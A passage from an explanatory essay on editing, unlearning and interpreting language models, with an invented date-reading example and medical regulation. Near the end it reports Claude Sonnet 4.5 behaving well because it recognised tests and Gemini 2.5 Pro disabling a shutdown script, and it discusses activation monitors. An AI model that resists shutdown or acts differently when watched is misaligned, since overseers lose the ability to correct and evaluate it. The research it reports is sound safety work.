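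An unedited model has the same problem, though. If it retrieves "French" at the end of the name, it does so before it processes "not". A fair comparison would measure how often the unedited model completes "Her mother language is not" with "French". If it often does, part of the failure comes from the original model rather than the edit.

In the study's second test, which doesn't depend on negation, the edited model has to judge whether the statement "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" is true or false. A model that had really learned the new fact should answer "true". All the methods did much worse on this than on the usual test, in which the right answer is the word "English". Together, the two tests are good evidence that the edits mostly link a name to a word. The paper's conclusion that edits are "likely to be based on shortcuts" is slightly more careful.

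The study shows that an edit success rate near 100% can mean very little, even when the edit also works for several wordings of the same question. It doesn't show that every way of updating a model fails. It left out methods that keep new facts in a separate store and retrieve them when needed, so we can't tell from it whether those would handle "not" any better.

### A thousand edits

People who maintain a model will want to correct more than one fact, but edits that look harmless one at a time can together damage the model. Edit success, the usual score, may not show the damage. In a September 2026 study of five pairings of a model with an editing method, three had fallen to chance on MMLU (about 25%, since questions have four options) after 1,000 edits, while edit success was still 1.00.

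A model can score perfectly on the edited facts and still be useless, because edit success measures only those facts. Locality tests after a single edit may also miss the problem. Suppose each edit breaks a random one in 1,000 of the model's other answers, for a locality of 99.9%. After 1,000 edits, only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, of those answers would still be intact. This estimate assumes that each edit does independent damage, which real edits don't. The total damage could be smaller, if later edits repeat the same mistakes, or larger, if they keep pushing the same layer in one direction until everything after it stops working. The effect of one edit is therefore not enough to predict the effect of 1,000.

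Two of the five pairings did not fall to chance, so collapse isn't inevitable. But an editor would have to measure general ability during the series of edits to find out whether their pairing collapses.

### Hidden or removed?

An edit can pass every test so far and still leave the old information in the model. This matters most for unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge. Researchers usually test unlearning with multiple-choice questions from the WMDP benchmark and count a drop in accuracy toward chance as success. But a model can score near chance either because it no longer has the information or because something blocks the answer.

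A model that guesses on four-option questions gets about 25% right. If an edited model gets only 5% right, it must still have information about which answers are correct, because it couldn't avoid them so consistently otherwise. A score of 25% could mean either that the information is gone or that the model still has it.

Shone and Dunlap studied public models that other researchers had trained to forget the cybersecurity part of WMDP. They compared each model's neurons with those of the original to find out how each family of methods lowered the score and whether the facts were still there. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Where the unlearning generalizes, they describe its mechanism as similar to a backdoor. In an ordinary backdoor, a trigger phrase switches on a bad behavior. Here, the dangerous topic would trigger a failure to answer.

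When Guo and colleagues edited the locations chosen by causal tracing, the edits hid athletes' sports in much the same way. How much this matters depends on who has the weights. If a company runs the model on its own servers, users can only try to get around the block with clever prompts, but if it publishes the weights, anyone can retrain the model or look for the blocking neurons and switch them off.

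Features give an editor more direct access to a topic, but they don't guarantee removal either. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) selected features for bioweapons by discarding those that were active too often on ordinary Wikipedia text (more than 1% of the time, for example), then keeping those most active on text about bioweapons. Suppressing even a single biology feature caused some unlearning. The Wikipedia filter protects text that resembles Wikipedia as a whole, but a feature for viruses could easily pass it, since most of Wikipedia isn't about viruses. Suppressing that feature might damage the model's answers about vaccines.

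The information may also survive in a part of the model that the edit didn't change. Most weight edits change MLP layers, but each token's embedding, the vector the model starts with, already contains information about the token's meaning. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) proposes EMBER, which edits embeddings too. It rewrites the embeddings of words related to a concept as sums of a few shared features, identifies the features that match the concept, and erases them from a small set of tokens. For example, if the embedding for "wand" were 0.8 × magic + 0.5 × wood, erasing magic would leave 0.5 × wood, and the model could still write about sticks.

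Anthropic describes a different approach, in which training confines dangerous knowledge to a known subset of the parameters so that developers can delete that subset afterwards. This avoids searching for the knowledge in a finished model. However, developers have to decide before training what they may want to remove, and the method does not help with models already trained without it.

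## What evidence should come before editing a deployed model?

The field has no agreed standard of evidence for editing a model that people already use. It also lacks a shared way of checking explanations, according to Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*. They cite two peer-reviewed studies that contradicted each other about the same mechanism. A third study found both partly right, but their methods differed too much for a direct comparison. Lan and colleagues want researchers to write guidelines together and keep revising them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, offers its own checklists and evaluation protocol, but these are not an agreed standard.

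The stages below therefore combine recent proposals with lessons from the tests and failures in earlier sections. Nobody has tried them as a set.

| Stage | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The description holds on fresh data | The description fits only the texts used to write it |
| The intervention has the predicted effect | The unit detects something without controlling it |
| Matched random units don't have this effect | Any similar disturbance would have done the same |
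| The edit beats simpler remedies | The edit adds risk for no benefit |
| Written predictions of side effects come true | The explanation fits only in hindsight |
| General ability and safety stay within set limits | The edit does damage that nobody predicted |
| The edit survives fine-tuning and quantization | The fix is missing from the version people use |
| The developer can reverse the edit and watches it after release | Failures are too rare or unusual for the tests |

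In an invented example, a travel company's assistant answers a million emails a day for its British site, and the same model serves its American site. British customers write 3 April as 03/04, but the assistant reads 8% of such dates as March 4. One of the model's neurons has the description "dates with the month first", and an engineer proposes deleting the neuron by setting its output vector to zero.

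### Testing the description and the neuron

The engineer first turns the description into predictions that could be wrong. The neuron should fire on 03/25 but not on 25/03 or on "3/4 nights" (three or four nights). The engineer then tests 200 examples of each kind, from emails that arrived after someone wrote the description. The neuron fires on 184 of the month-first dates, 12 of the day-first dates and 30 of the phrases like "3/4 nights". The description mostly holds, but the 30 responses to those phrases suggest that deleting the neuron could change how the assistant reads the length of a stay.

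Next, the engineer runs the model on 500 new British emails that contain ambiguous dates, replacing the neuron's activation with its average value. The number of misread dates falls from 40 to 10, as predicted.

The engineer should choose the settings for this test before looking at the results. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched GPT-2 Small for the circuit behind one task using 15,840 combinations of settings, all based on published work. Of these, 7,561 led to a claim about how the model works, and 73.2% of pairs of claims disagreed. An analyst who tried several combinations and reported only the best one could therefore support many different claims.

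The effect might also have little to do with dates. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) warns that a component can matter to the model's behavior and carry readable information without having the role researchers assign to it. The engineer therefore repeats the test on 200 random neurons from the same layer that fire about as often and as strongly as the chosen one. The best of them lowers the number of misread dates only to 36. If the chosen neuron were no different from the others, it would have a 1 in 201 chance of coming first.

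### Searching through thousands of neurons

A neuron that does nothing has a 1 in 201 chance of ranking first against 200 random neurons. Ranking first is good evidence if the engineer picked the neuron in advance because of its description, but weak evidence if the neuron came from a search. In a search through 10,000 neurons that do nothing, about 50 would rank first against their own 200 random neurons by luck.

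Suppose a tester screens 10,000 neurons that have no effect on a behavior and keeps those with p < 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce a result this strong less than 1% of the time. About 100 will pass. If the layer also has five neurons that do affect the behavior, and all five pass, about 95% of the neurons kept are still false positives.

One solution is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Using p < 0.05/10,000, or 0.000005, keeps the chance of any false find below 5%. Another is to retest the 100 finds on new prompts, where only about one idle neuron should pass at p < 0.01. The tester should report only the effects from the second test, because the neurons passed the first one partly by luck.

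### Bounds that allow for looking early

Testers often check results as they arrive and stop testing once the results look good. This makes an ordinary confidence interval too optimistic, because each check is another chance for a lucky result. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides confidence bounds that stay valid however often the tester checks.

1. The tester declares which inputs and interventions the claim covers, and a score from 0 to 1 for each test. For example, the score could be the share of a lost behavior that comes back when the tester restores some of the model's activations.
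2. The tester samples inputs and interventions at random, and updates an upper and a lower bound on the average score after each test.
3. The tester stops when, say, the lower bound passes 0.90.

The simplest version adapts Hoeffding's inequality, which also gave the margins for neuron labels. After n tests, the margin on either side of the average is

bₙ = √( ln(2/δₙ) / (2n) ), where δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

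Here δ is the total risk of error that the tester accepts, such as 5%. The formula spreads this risk over every possible stopping point, in shares δₙ that add up to δ. After 2,000 tests the margin is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for a tester who looks only once, at the end.

A second version gets much tighter bounds by imagining a gambler for each possible true average m. The gambler starts with one dollar and bets that the scores will differ from m. After each score B, the gambler's money is multiplied by

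1 + λ(B − m)

where λ is a stake chosen before the score is known. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. When a gambler does reach 20 dollars, the tester rules out that m. For example, if m is 0.90, the stake is 0.5 and every score is 1, the money grows by 5% per test and passes 20 dollars after 62 tests.

Asiaee tested both versions on GPT-2 Small, using a task where the model completes a sentence with the right name. Restoring a circuit of 13 attention heads recovered 97.2% of the lost behavior on average. The betting version needed 102 tests to certify that the true figure was at least 90%, while the simpler version needed 1,875.

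Such a certificate covers only the interventions that the tester declared. Asiaee removed half the units in one layer of a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, and compared the smaller network with the original while swapping activations between images. The best version agreed with the original 99.0% of the time when each remaining unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. A certified high score also doesn't show that somebody picked the right units, so testers still need random controls. When Asiaee chose the remaining units at random, the network still agreed 95.4% of the time with the 10% chance of swapping, and passed the 90% mark after 249 tests.

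The method also lets testers concentrate on likely failures, then reweight the results so that they still describe the declared tests. This didn't save any work in Asiaee's comparison, where certifying a borderline case took a median of 3,800 tests with a sampler that learned from earlier failures, compared with 1,217 for plain random sampling.

Testers who scan many units can combine these bounds with the Bonferroni correction if they run moderately more tests. With Hoeffding's inequality and a fixed number of tests, correcting for 10,000 units takes about 3.5 times as many tests per unit for the same margin. Asiaee says that none of this establishes whether the score captures the mechanism the researcher has in mind.

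### Simpler remedies

The travel company could instead add one line to the system prompt: "Customers on this site write the day before the month." Prompting has outperformed feature steering before, so this line could well work as well as the edit or better.

On 2,000 new emails with ambiguous dates, the model misreads 60 dates with the instruction and 40 with the edit. Fifteen emails are misread either way, so the comparison depends on the 45 misread only with the instruction and the 25 misread only with the edit. If the two remedies were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The edit is probably better, but only by about one percentage point. Many companies would sensibly choose the instruction, because they can change it in a minute. Suppose this company continues with the edit.

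### Predicting the side effects

An engineer who looks for side effects only after an edit can usually find a reason to call each one harmless. Writing down predictions before the edit makes this harder. In January 2026, Fazl Barez of Oxford proposed a full process of this kind in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*.

Barez's main example is a doctor who asks why a model advised against surgery, learns that it gave too much weight to the patient's age, and asks for a correction. An AI agent would first consider rival explanations. A neuron that fires on "patient age 72" might detect age, or it might detect risk factors in general. The agent could test this with a young patient who has many risk factors and an older one who has few. If the neuron detects risk in general, deleting it to fix the age bias would also remove legitimate judgments about risk.

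The agent would then try several edits on held-out cases, estimate the side effects of each and ask the doctor to approve one. Afterward, it would check four things:

- whether the targeted behavior has changed
- whether other abilities have suffered
- whether the bias has returned in another form, such as through the date of birth
- whether the model's explanations still match its behavior

Later tests would try to bring back the old behavior with adversarial prompts and a little fine-tuning. Monitoring would continue while people use the model.

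Barez's paper is a research agenda without results. Its assumption that a successful fix proves the agent found the right location is doubtful, because experiments by Hase and colleagues and by Wang and Veitch contradict it.

The travel company's engineer writes down three predictions before editing the weights. On the British site, the assistant will misread fewer than 3% of ambiguous dates. Its error rate will rise by at most one percentage point, both on phrases like "3/4 nights" and on dates on the American site. The first two predictions hold, but misread dates on the American site rise from 2% to 9% because the neuron was helping the model there. The company decides to use the edited weights only on the British site, so it has to maintain two versions of the model.

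### Three thousand tests without a failure

Since earlier edits have damaged arithmetic and general knowledge, the engineer also needs tests unrelated to dates. The engineer should decide in advance how large a drop in score is acceptable, then use enough questions to detect a drop of that size. If a model gets 80% of 1,000 exam questions right, the 95% margin of error is about 2.5 points, so a one-point drop could easily go undetected.

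Safety tests have another source of noise, because a model can refuse a harmful request once and comply the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) collected 20 responses from Llama 3.1 8B to each prompt and found that a single response agreed with the majority only 92.5% of the time. Someone who collects one response before an edit and one after could mistake this randomness for an effect of the edit.

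Suppose the edited assistant then answers 3,000 independent test emails without a serious error. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 0.1%. An assistant that answers a million emails a day could still make about 1,000 serious errors in that time.

In general, n tests without a failure give an upper bound of 3/n on the failure rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the same rule for drug trials in which a particular side effect never appears, as well as its use for subgroups. If only 30 of the 3,000 emails come from wheelchair users, the bound for them is 3/30, or 10%.

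The number of tests needed grows quickly as the reliability target gets stricter. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) note that a model right 99.9% of the time fails 1,000 times in a million queries, while one right 99.999% of the time fails 10 times. Even if no test failed, the engineer would need about 300,000 tests to show the higher reliability.

Some methods can estimate the rate of rare failures with less testing. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, compare a model's output probabilities before and after fine-tuning. They push these probabilities in the opposite direction from the fine-tuning until the failure is common enough to count, then work back to the rare rate. With up to about 1,000 labeled outputs, they could estimate rates as low as 1 in 100,000. In 37 of 41 cases,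 the estimate was within a factor of three of the direct measurement. The method needs two versions of a model, which an editor has, but they tested it on fine-tuning, not on edits to single neurons. It also works only for failures that the tester can already name and recognize.

### Why test prompts may not represent real use

All these bounds assume that the test prompts resemble the real ones, which often isn't true. Kim and colleagues found that failures cluster on a few inputs. They varied the names and numbers in a math problem about juggling balls, and about 82% of one model's failures came from versions in which 2/7 of the golf balls were blue. A test set without that fraction would have underestimated the model's failure rate by a factor of more than five.

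The travel company could easily make this mistake. If the engineer collects test emails in March, few will be about Christmas trips. And if the 3,000 tests are 100 emails reworded 30 times each, they aren't independent. If failures depend mostly on the email and not on its wording, the upper bound on the failure rate is nearer 3/100 than 3/3,000.

Even perfectly representative tests miss some failures, because real use involves so many more prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each test prompt's probability of producing a bad response, even if it hasn't produced one yet. They then use the highest of these probabilities to predict the highest one in a much larger set of prompts. In 86% of cases, forecasts from 900 prompts about dangerous substances came within a factor of ten of the true highest probability among 90,000. The method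 works for larger samples of the same kind of prompt, but it can't predict new kinds of prompts that customers may send later.

### The version that people use

Developers often quantize a model before release, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. With b bits, the gap between neighboring values is the range of the weights divided by 2ᵇ − 1. If the weights span a range of 1.5, the gap is about 0.006 with 8 bits and 0.1 with 4 bits.

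If an edit changes a weight by 0.01, the weight will therefore usually round to the same 4-bit value as before. *CACHE-UK* (2026) treats any change smaller than the gap between values as completely lost. This slightly overstates the loss, because about one weight in ten would be close enough to a rounding boundary to jump by the full 0.1, but rounding still leaves only a noisy version of the edit. In the paper's 4-bit tests, models edited with standard methods gave the new answer almost every time to the original question, but only 12% to 22% of the time when the question was reworded.

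Quantization can also restore knowledge that a developer tried to remove. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge after unlearning and 83% after 4-bit quantization. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) explains that unlearning methods keep their changes small to protect the model's other abilities, so rounding mostly undoes them. The travel company's edit, by contrast, sets whole vectors to zero, which most quantization schemes can store exactly, and the rate of misread dates stays at 2% after quantization.

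Later fine-tuning is a bigger problem for the company, and an engineer can't tell in advance how well edits will survive it. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) tested 254 combinations of models, editing methods and fine-tuning methods. In the worst case for LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that uses less compute, the success rate of 1,000 edits to Llama 2 fell from 93.23% to 50.45%. In another case, 1,000 edits to GPT-J still worked 99% of the time after full fine-tuning.

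When the company fine-tunes its assistant on a month of new emails, the rate of misread dates rises from 2% to 5%. Training may have given the deleted neuron a new output vector, or other neurons may have taken over its function. The engineer can set the vector to zero again, but has to repeat the tests after every round of fine-tuning.

### Releasing the edit

The company keeps the original weights and first sends 1% of its British emails, or 10,000 a day, to the edited model. Suppose the edit causes a serious error in 0.05% of emails. The 3,000 tests had a 22% chance of missing it. The trial should produce about five such errors a day, and the chance of seeing none on the first day is under 1%. At full scale, the error would have affected 500 customers a day.

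This helps only if someone notices the errors. A customer with a booking for the wrong month may not find out until they arrive at the hotel. The company therefore spells out the month in every confirmation email, and decides beforehand how many complaints will make it restore the old weights. Restoring them won't correct bookings the edited model has already made. It could also undo other improvements, unless the company keeps a record of each edit. Barez, by contrast, presents the permanence of edits as an advantage, but acknowledges that their effects can compound.

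### Are behavioral tests enough?

One could reasonably argue that the company doesn't need to know what the neuron does. If the edited assistant reads dates correctly and passes every other test, the explanation adds nothing that customers would care about. Developers release fine-tuned models on the basis of such tests without explaining every change in the weights. A wrong explanation can also do harm by making an edit look safer than it is.

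Lan and colleagues answer that someone still has to define what "works" means. A company's claim that a method steers a model well depends on a benchmark, which may leave out the cases that matter after release. This is a good argument for better tests, but it doesn't show that anyone needs an explanation.

A better argument is that two edits can pass the same tests for different reasons. For example, retraining showed which of Guo and colleagues' edits had only hidden the old facts. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that behavioral benchmarks measure what a model does but not how or why.

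But current explanations also have serious weaknesses. The same paper judged four families of methods, including sparse autoencoders and probes, by whether their claims can be proved wrong, whether others can reproduce them, and whether they predict anything new. None met all three criteria.

An explanation doesn't have to be complete to be useful, but it should help people choose tests they would otherwise have missed. In the invented example, the description "dates with the month first" gave the engineer a reason to test the American site. Without that test, the company would have released the edit there too and more than quadrupled the rate of misread dates.

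## What more do safety-critical settings demand?

A hospital needs stronger evidence than the travel company does before it accepts an edited model. The travel company can refund a customer whose booking is for the wrong month, but a hospital can't always undo the harm from a missed case of pneumonia.

### A neuron labeled "lung opacity"

Yan and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a model that reads chest X-rays. The model predicts pneumonia, and the explanation attributes this to a neuron labeled "lung opacity", the medical term for an area of the lung that looks whiter than it should. The neuron actually responds to markings that a particular hospital puts on its images.

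A wrong label like this could easily pass an observational test. Suppose Hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 X-rays, but only A marks its images. Opacity is visible in 300 of A's images and 50 of B's, because A treats sicker patients. The neuron fires equally strongly on all of A's images and on none of B's. It fires on 86% of the images with opacity (300 of 350) and 42% of those without it (700 of 1,650). That gives an AUROC of 0.72, so the neuron looks like a fairly good detector of opacity.

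Within either hospital, the neuron's activation never varies, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5, the same as guessing. Scoring the two hospitals separately would reveal the mistake, as would covering the marking and checking whether the neuron still fires.

A clinician who trusts the label could make mistakes at both hospitals. At Hospital A, the model might predict pneumonia for a patient whose lungs look clear, and give "lung opacity" as the reason. The clinician may treat this as a second opinion on the lungs, prescribe antibiotics and stop looking for the real cause of the symptoms, such as a blood clot. But the neuron fired because the patient is at Hospital A, which the clinician already knew. At Hospital B, the neuron never fires, so "lung opacity" never appears in the explanation. A clinician there might conclude that the lungs are healthy and send home a patient who has pneumonia.

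An engineer would make a different mistake. After hearing that the model misses cases at Hospital B, the engineer might decide that it pays too little attention to opacity, and double the neuron's output vector. Suppose the model diagnoses pneumonia when a total score is above zero:

| Patient | Score from the rest of the model | Neuron's contribution before and after | Total before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
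| Healthy, Hospital A | −1.5 | 1, then 2 | −0.5, then 0.5 |
| Pneumonia, Hospital B | −0.5 | 0, then 0 | −0.5, then −0.5 |

The edit causes a false alarm at Hospital A and does not help the patient at Hospital B. It could still look like an improvement in a test on pneumonia patients from Hospital A, since the model would now detect pneumonia in more of them.

Even an engineer who knew what the neuron responds to would find it hard to decide whether to delete it. Deleting it is probably right if other hospitals will use the model, but this might make the model less accurate at Hospital A, where the marking correctly indicated that pneumonia was more likely.

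### Rare errors and the burden of proof

Overall accuracy is a poor guide when some errors are much worse than others. Suppose an edit prevents 200 unnecessary follow-up scans per 100,000 X-rays but makes the model miss five more collapsed lungs. The total number of errors falls by 195, yet few doctors would accept the edit. A tester therefore has to count the most dangerous types of error separately and set a limit for each.

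Enough test cases are hard to collect when a condition is rare. If it appears in one X-ray in 2,000, a random sample of 10,000 contains only about five examples. An edited model that recognizes all five could still miss up to 45% of such cases, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering this bound to 1% takes about 300 examples, or 600,000 random X-rays. Hospitals can search their records for known cases instead, but these exclude the ones that doctors missed, which may be the hardest to recognize.

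The travel company could release its edit to 1% of customers and watch for complaints. In a hospital, such a trial could injure patients, so the developer has to show beforehand that the edit is safe enough, and finding no evidence of harm doesn't show that. Suppose the original model detects 180 of 200 pneumonia cases and the edited one detects 176 of another 200. The difference is not statistically significant, but the true change could be anything from a loss of about 8 percentage points to a gain of about 4. If the hospital had decided in advance to accept a loss of at most 3 points, the edit would fail.

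With about 770 cases for each model, the margin of error would shrink to 3 points. Testing both models on the same X-rays usually takes fewer cases, because the models will agree on most of them.

### What American regulators recommend

In the United States, the maker of a medical device that uses AI can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorize some future changes in advance. The details are in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The current version is from August 2025, and FDA still recommends a plan with the same three parts:

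- a description of the planned changes
- the methods for making and testing them, including the results that count as a pass
- an assessment of the benefits and risks

FDA's guidance is not binding, but it explains how the agency interprets binding laws. Once FDA has authorized a plan, the maker can make the changes in it without applying again. An engineer could therefore delete a neuron without a new application if the authorized plan includes that change.

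| Situation | What the maker has to do |
|---|---|
| The plan includes the edit, and the maker followed its methods | Document the edit and release it |
| The plan includes the edit, but the maker departed from its methods or the edit missed its performance target | Most likely apply again before release |
| The plan doesn't include the edit | Assess the edit, and apply again if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |

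A company that breaks its plan may be selling what the law calls an adulterated and misbranded device, which FDA can seize.

These plans suit retraining better than neuron edits. FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. The types it lists as suitable include retraining on new data, accepting images from new scanners, and adapting the device to a particular group of patients. A company can't include the deletion of a neuron in a plan before anyone knows what that neuron does. It could propose a general procedure for finding and removing faulty units, but it is unclear whether FDA would consider that specific enough.

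The FDA also recommends that test data come from several sites, generally different from the ones that supplied the training data. Testing this way would probably expose the problem with the X-ray model, because its accuracy would drop at hospitals that don't use the marking. It requires no knowledge of the model's neurons. It wouldn't tell the engineer what caused the drop, though a neuron-level investigation might.

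The company also has to keep its users informed. FDA recommends that the device's labeling describe the changes, the data behind them and how the device now performs. If a company changes the model at only some hospitals, as the travel company did with its two sites, its plan should explain which local conditions justify the difference. Clinicians using the X-ray model would need to know that an explanation they had relied on, "lung opacity", was wrong.

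### European rules

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies many medical devices as "high-risk" systems. Article 13 requires such systems to be transparent enough for the people who deploy them to interpret their output and use it properly, and Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life. Showing clinicians a false description of a neuron would reduce transparency, because it would make the system's output harder to interpret correctly.

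Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. Deleting a neuron could qualify if it made the system less accurate for some patients, however small the change to the weights. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 where the AI is part of a product such as a medical device. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing both dates.

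The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published a concept paper in 2024 on machine learning that assists or works alongside people. It separates the explanations that engineers and accident investigators need from those that pilots need while flying. Evidence about neurons could plausibly help engineers and investigators, but it is of little use to a pilot who needs to know whether to follow a warning.

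None of these rules depends on what a particular neuron represents. A developer can offer tests of internal units as supporting evidence, but still has to test the whole system. Changing individual units can weaken a model's trained safeguards, so developers must restrict who can make such changes.

### How AI companies use these tools

Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe using interpretability mainly to investigate and monitor models rather than to edit the ones they release. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to aim for a full account of how networks work, but now focuses more on research that could improve safety within 18 months.

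Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so a monitor that reads only the model's text may miss more. Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on tools for inspecting a model's internal activity, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

A monitor that often fails can still be useful if it catches actions another monitor misses. Suppose a monitor that reads the model's text misses 10% of dangerous actions, and one that reads its activations misses 40%. The second would be a poor defense on its own. But if it catches 60% of the actions the first misses, using both reduces the share missed from 10% to 4%. If it misses every action the first misses, it adds nothing. An edit can't serve as a backup in this way, because it changes the model's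 answers directly.

Interpretability has also helped to repair a safety test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to misbehave 0% of the time in Anthropic's existing alignment tests. The model had become good at recognizing tests and behaving well in them. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being evaluated, the rate rose to about 8%. Steering can also disturb a model in other ways, so a test like this needs a comparison with random vectors. But the researchers used steering only during testing, so any side effects didn't reach customers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that in a later audit of Claude Opus 4.6, natural language autoencoders revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

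Nanda, Engels and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team have given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks, and now judge a method by how well it performs a practical task. They had spent much of 2024 improving how well sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations, and concluded that they had learned little about what the autoencoders were useful for.

Nanda and colleagues expected a classifier built from a few readable features to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary classifier, but it mostly didn't. In the X-ray example, a hospital therefore shouldn't assume that a model with readable features will work well on another hospital's patients. Nanda and colleagues still find sparse autoencoders useful for discovering unexpected things inside a model, but researchers who already know what they are looking for do better to build a dataset for it.

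They also recommend trying simple methods first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was supposed to shut it down before it had finished a set of math problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that this apparent resistance to human control came from confusion about which instruction took priority. When they added a sentence saying that shutting down came first, the model always complied. Searching for "self-preservation neurons" instead could have taken an engineer weeks.

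### The case for models that need no separate explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that people should avoid this problem where they can. An explanation of an opaque model can't match it perfectly, since a perfect match would make the original model unnecessary. If an explanation is wrong for one patient in ten, nobody knows which ones.

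Rudin also disputed the common belief that an interpretable model has to be less accurate. In one of her examples, a few rules based on age, sex and number of past offenses predicted whether somebody would be arrested again about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary system used in American courts. Anybody can check such rules by reading them. Rudin's argument is strongest for data like this, where each input has a meaning by itself, unlike a single pixel of an X-ray or a single entry in a language model's residual stream.

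### Training with fewer connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI researchers Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make a language model's parts easier to follow by forcing most of its weights to be zero. They trained small models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

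They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double marks, and an attention head copies this information to the end of the string.

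Another circuit led to a prediction about when the model would fail. To decide whether a list of numbers needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and the model adds a second closing bracket if the average is above 0.15. After 10 tokens, two opening brackets give an average of 0.2, and the model gets the answer right. After 40 tokens, the same two brackets give an average of only 0.05, and it gets the answer wrong. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the full model makes this kind of mistake on long lists. A safety engineer would want this sort of help from an explanation, since a test set with only short lists would have missed the problem.

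However, their method is impractical for most uses. They describe the models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the best ordinary models. They have also struggled to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model has hundreds of times as many. Even for tasks they chose because they looked simple, a researcher needed about a day to understand each circuit.

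### Building concepts into a language model

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, report a much smaller drawback. They work at Guide Labs, which develops such models and so has an interest in the result. Their model, Steerling-8B, is mostly an ordinary transformer, with a layer of named concepts added just before the output. To train this layer, they built a system that labeled more than a trillion tokens of text with over 33,000 concepts.

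The score of each possible next token is the sum of the concepts' contributions, plus a remainder for whatever the named concepts don't cover. For example, a concept for lungs might add 2 to the score of "pneumonia", a concept for infection 1, and the remainder 0.5, for a total of 3.5. If an engineer switches off the infection concept in this layer, the score falls to exactly 2.5. Engineers can't predict the effect of switching off an ordinary neuron in an early layer this precisely, because later layers can change or cancel it.

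The concept layer makes up 4% of the model's parameters. In training runs covering a thousandfold range of compute, it reduced performance only slightly, and the reduction didn't grow with scale. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The named concepts also accounted for more of the output in larger models. These results are encouraging, but they cover models much smaller than the leading ones.

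The design also leaves part of the original problem unsolved, because the transformer below the exact sum still has to estimate how strongly each concept is present. If a similar X-ray model had a built-in "lung opacity" concept and was trained on images from our two hospitals, it could learn to detect that concept from the hospital's marking. The explanation would then correctly show how much the concept affected the diagnosis, but the concept's name would be wrong. Madsen and colleagues reduce this risk by training the concepts on labeled data, but testers would still have to check them at other hospitals.

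### The case for explaining ordinary models

Defenders of explaining ordinary models can reply that people already use these models and won't replace them all. Some, including Cammarata, also think special training is unnecessary, because researchers can already interpret most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If so, developers don't have to sacrifice performance.

Gao and colleagues are also working on a compromise. They train a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with small networks that translate between the two, so that the sparse model can be a readable stand-in. Their results are preliminary, and Rudin's objection would apply here too, because the stand-in might not match the original in the case that matters.

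Cammarata's argument is mostly about whether neurons are readable, but a readable neuron can still have the wrong label. A hospital choosing between an interpretable X-ray system and an opaque one should choose the interpretable one if it detects pneumonia as reliably at hospitals outside both systems' training data, because staff can check more of its reasoning. If it misses more cases, choosing it for its clearer explanations would harm patients.
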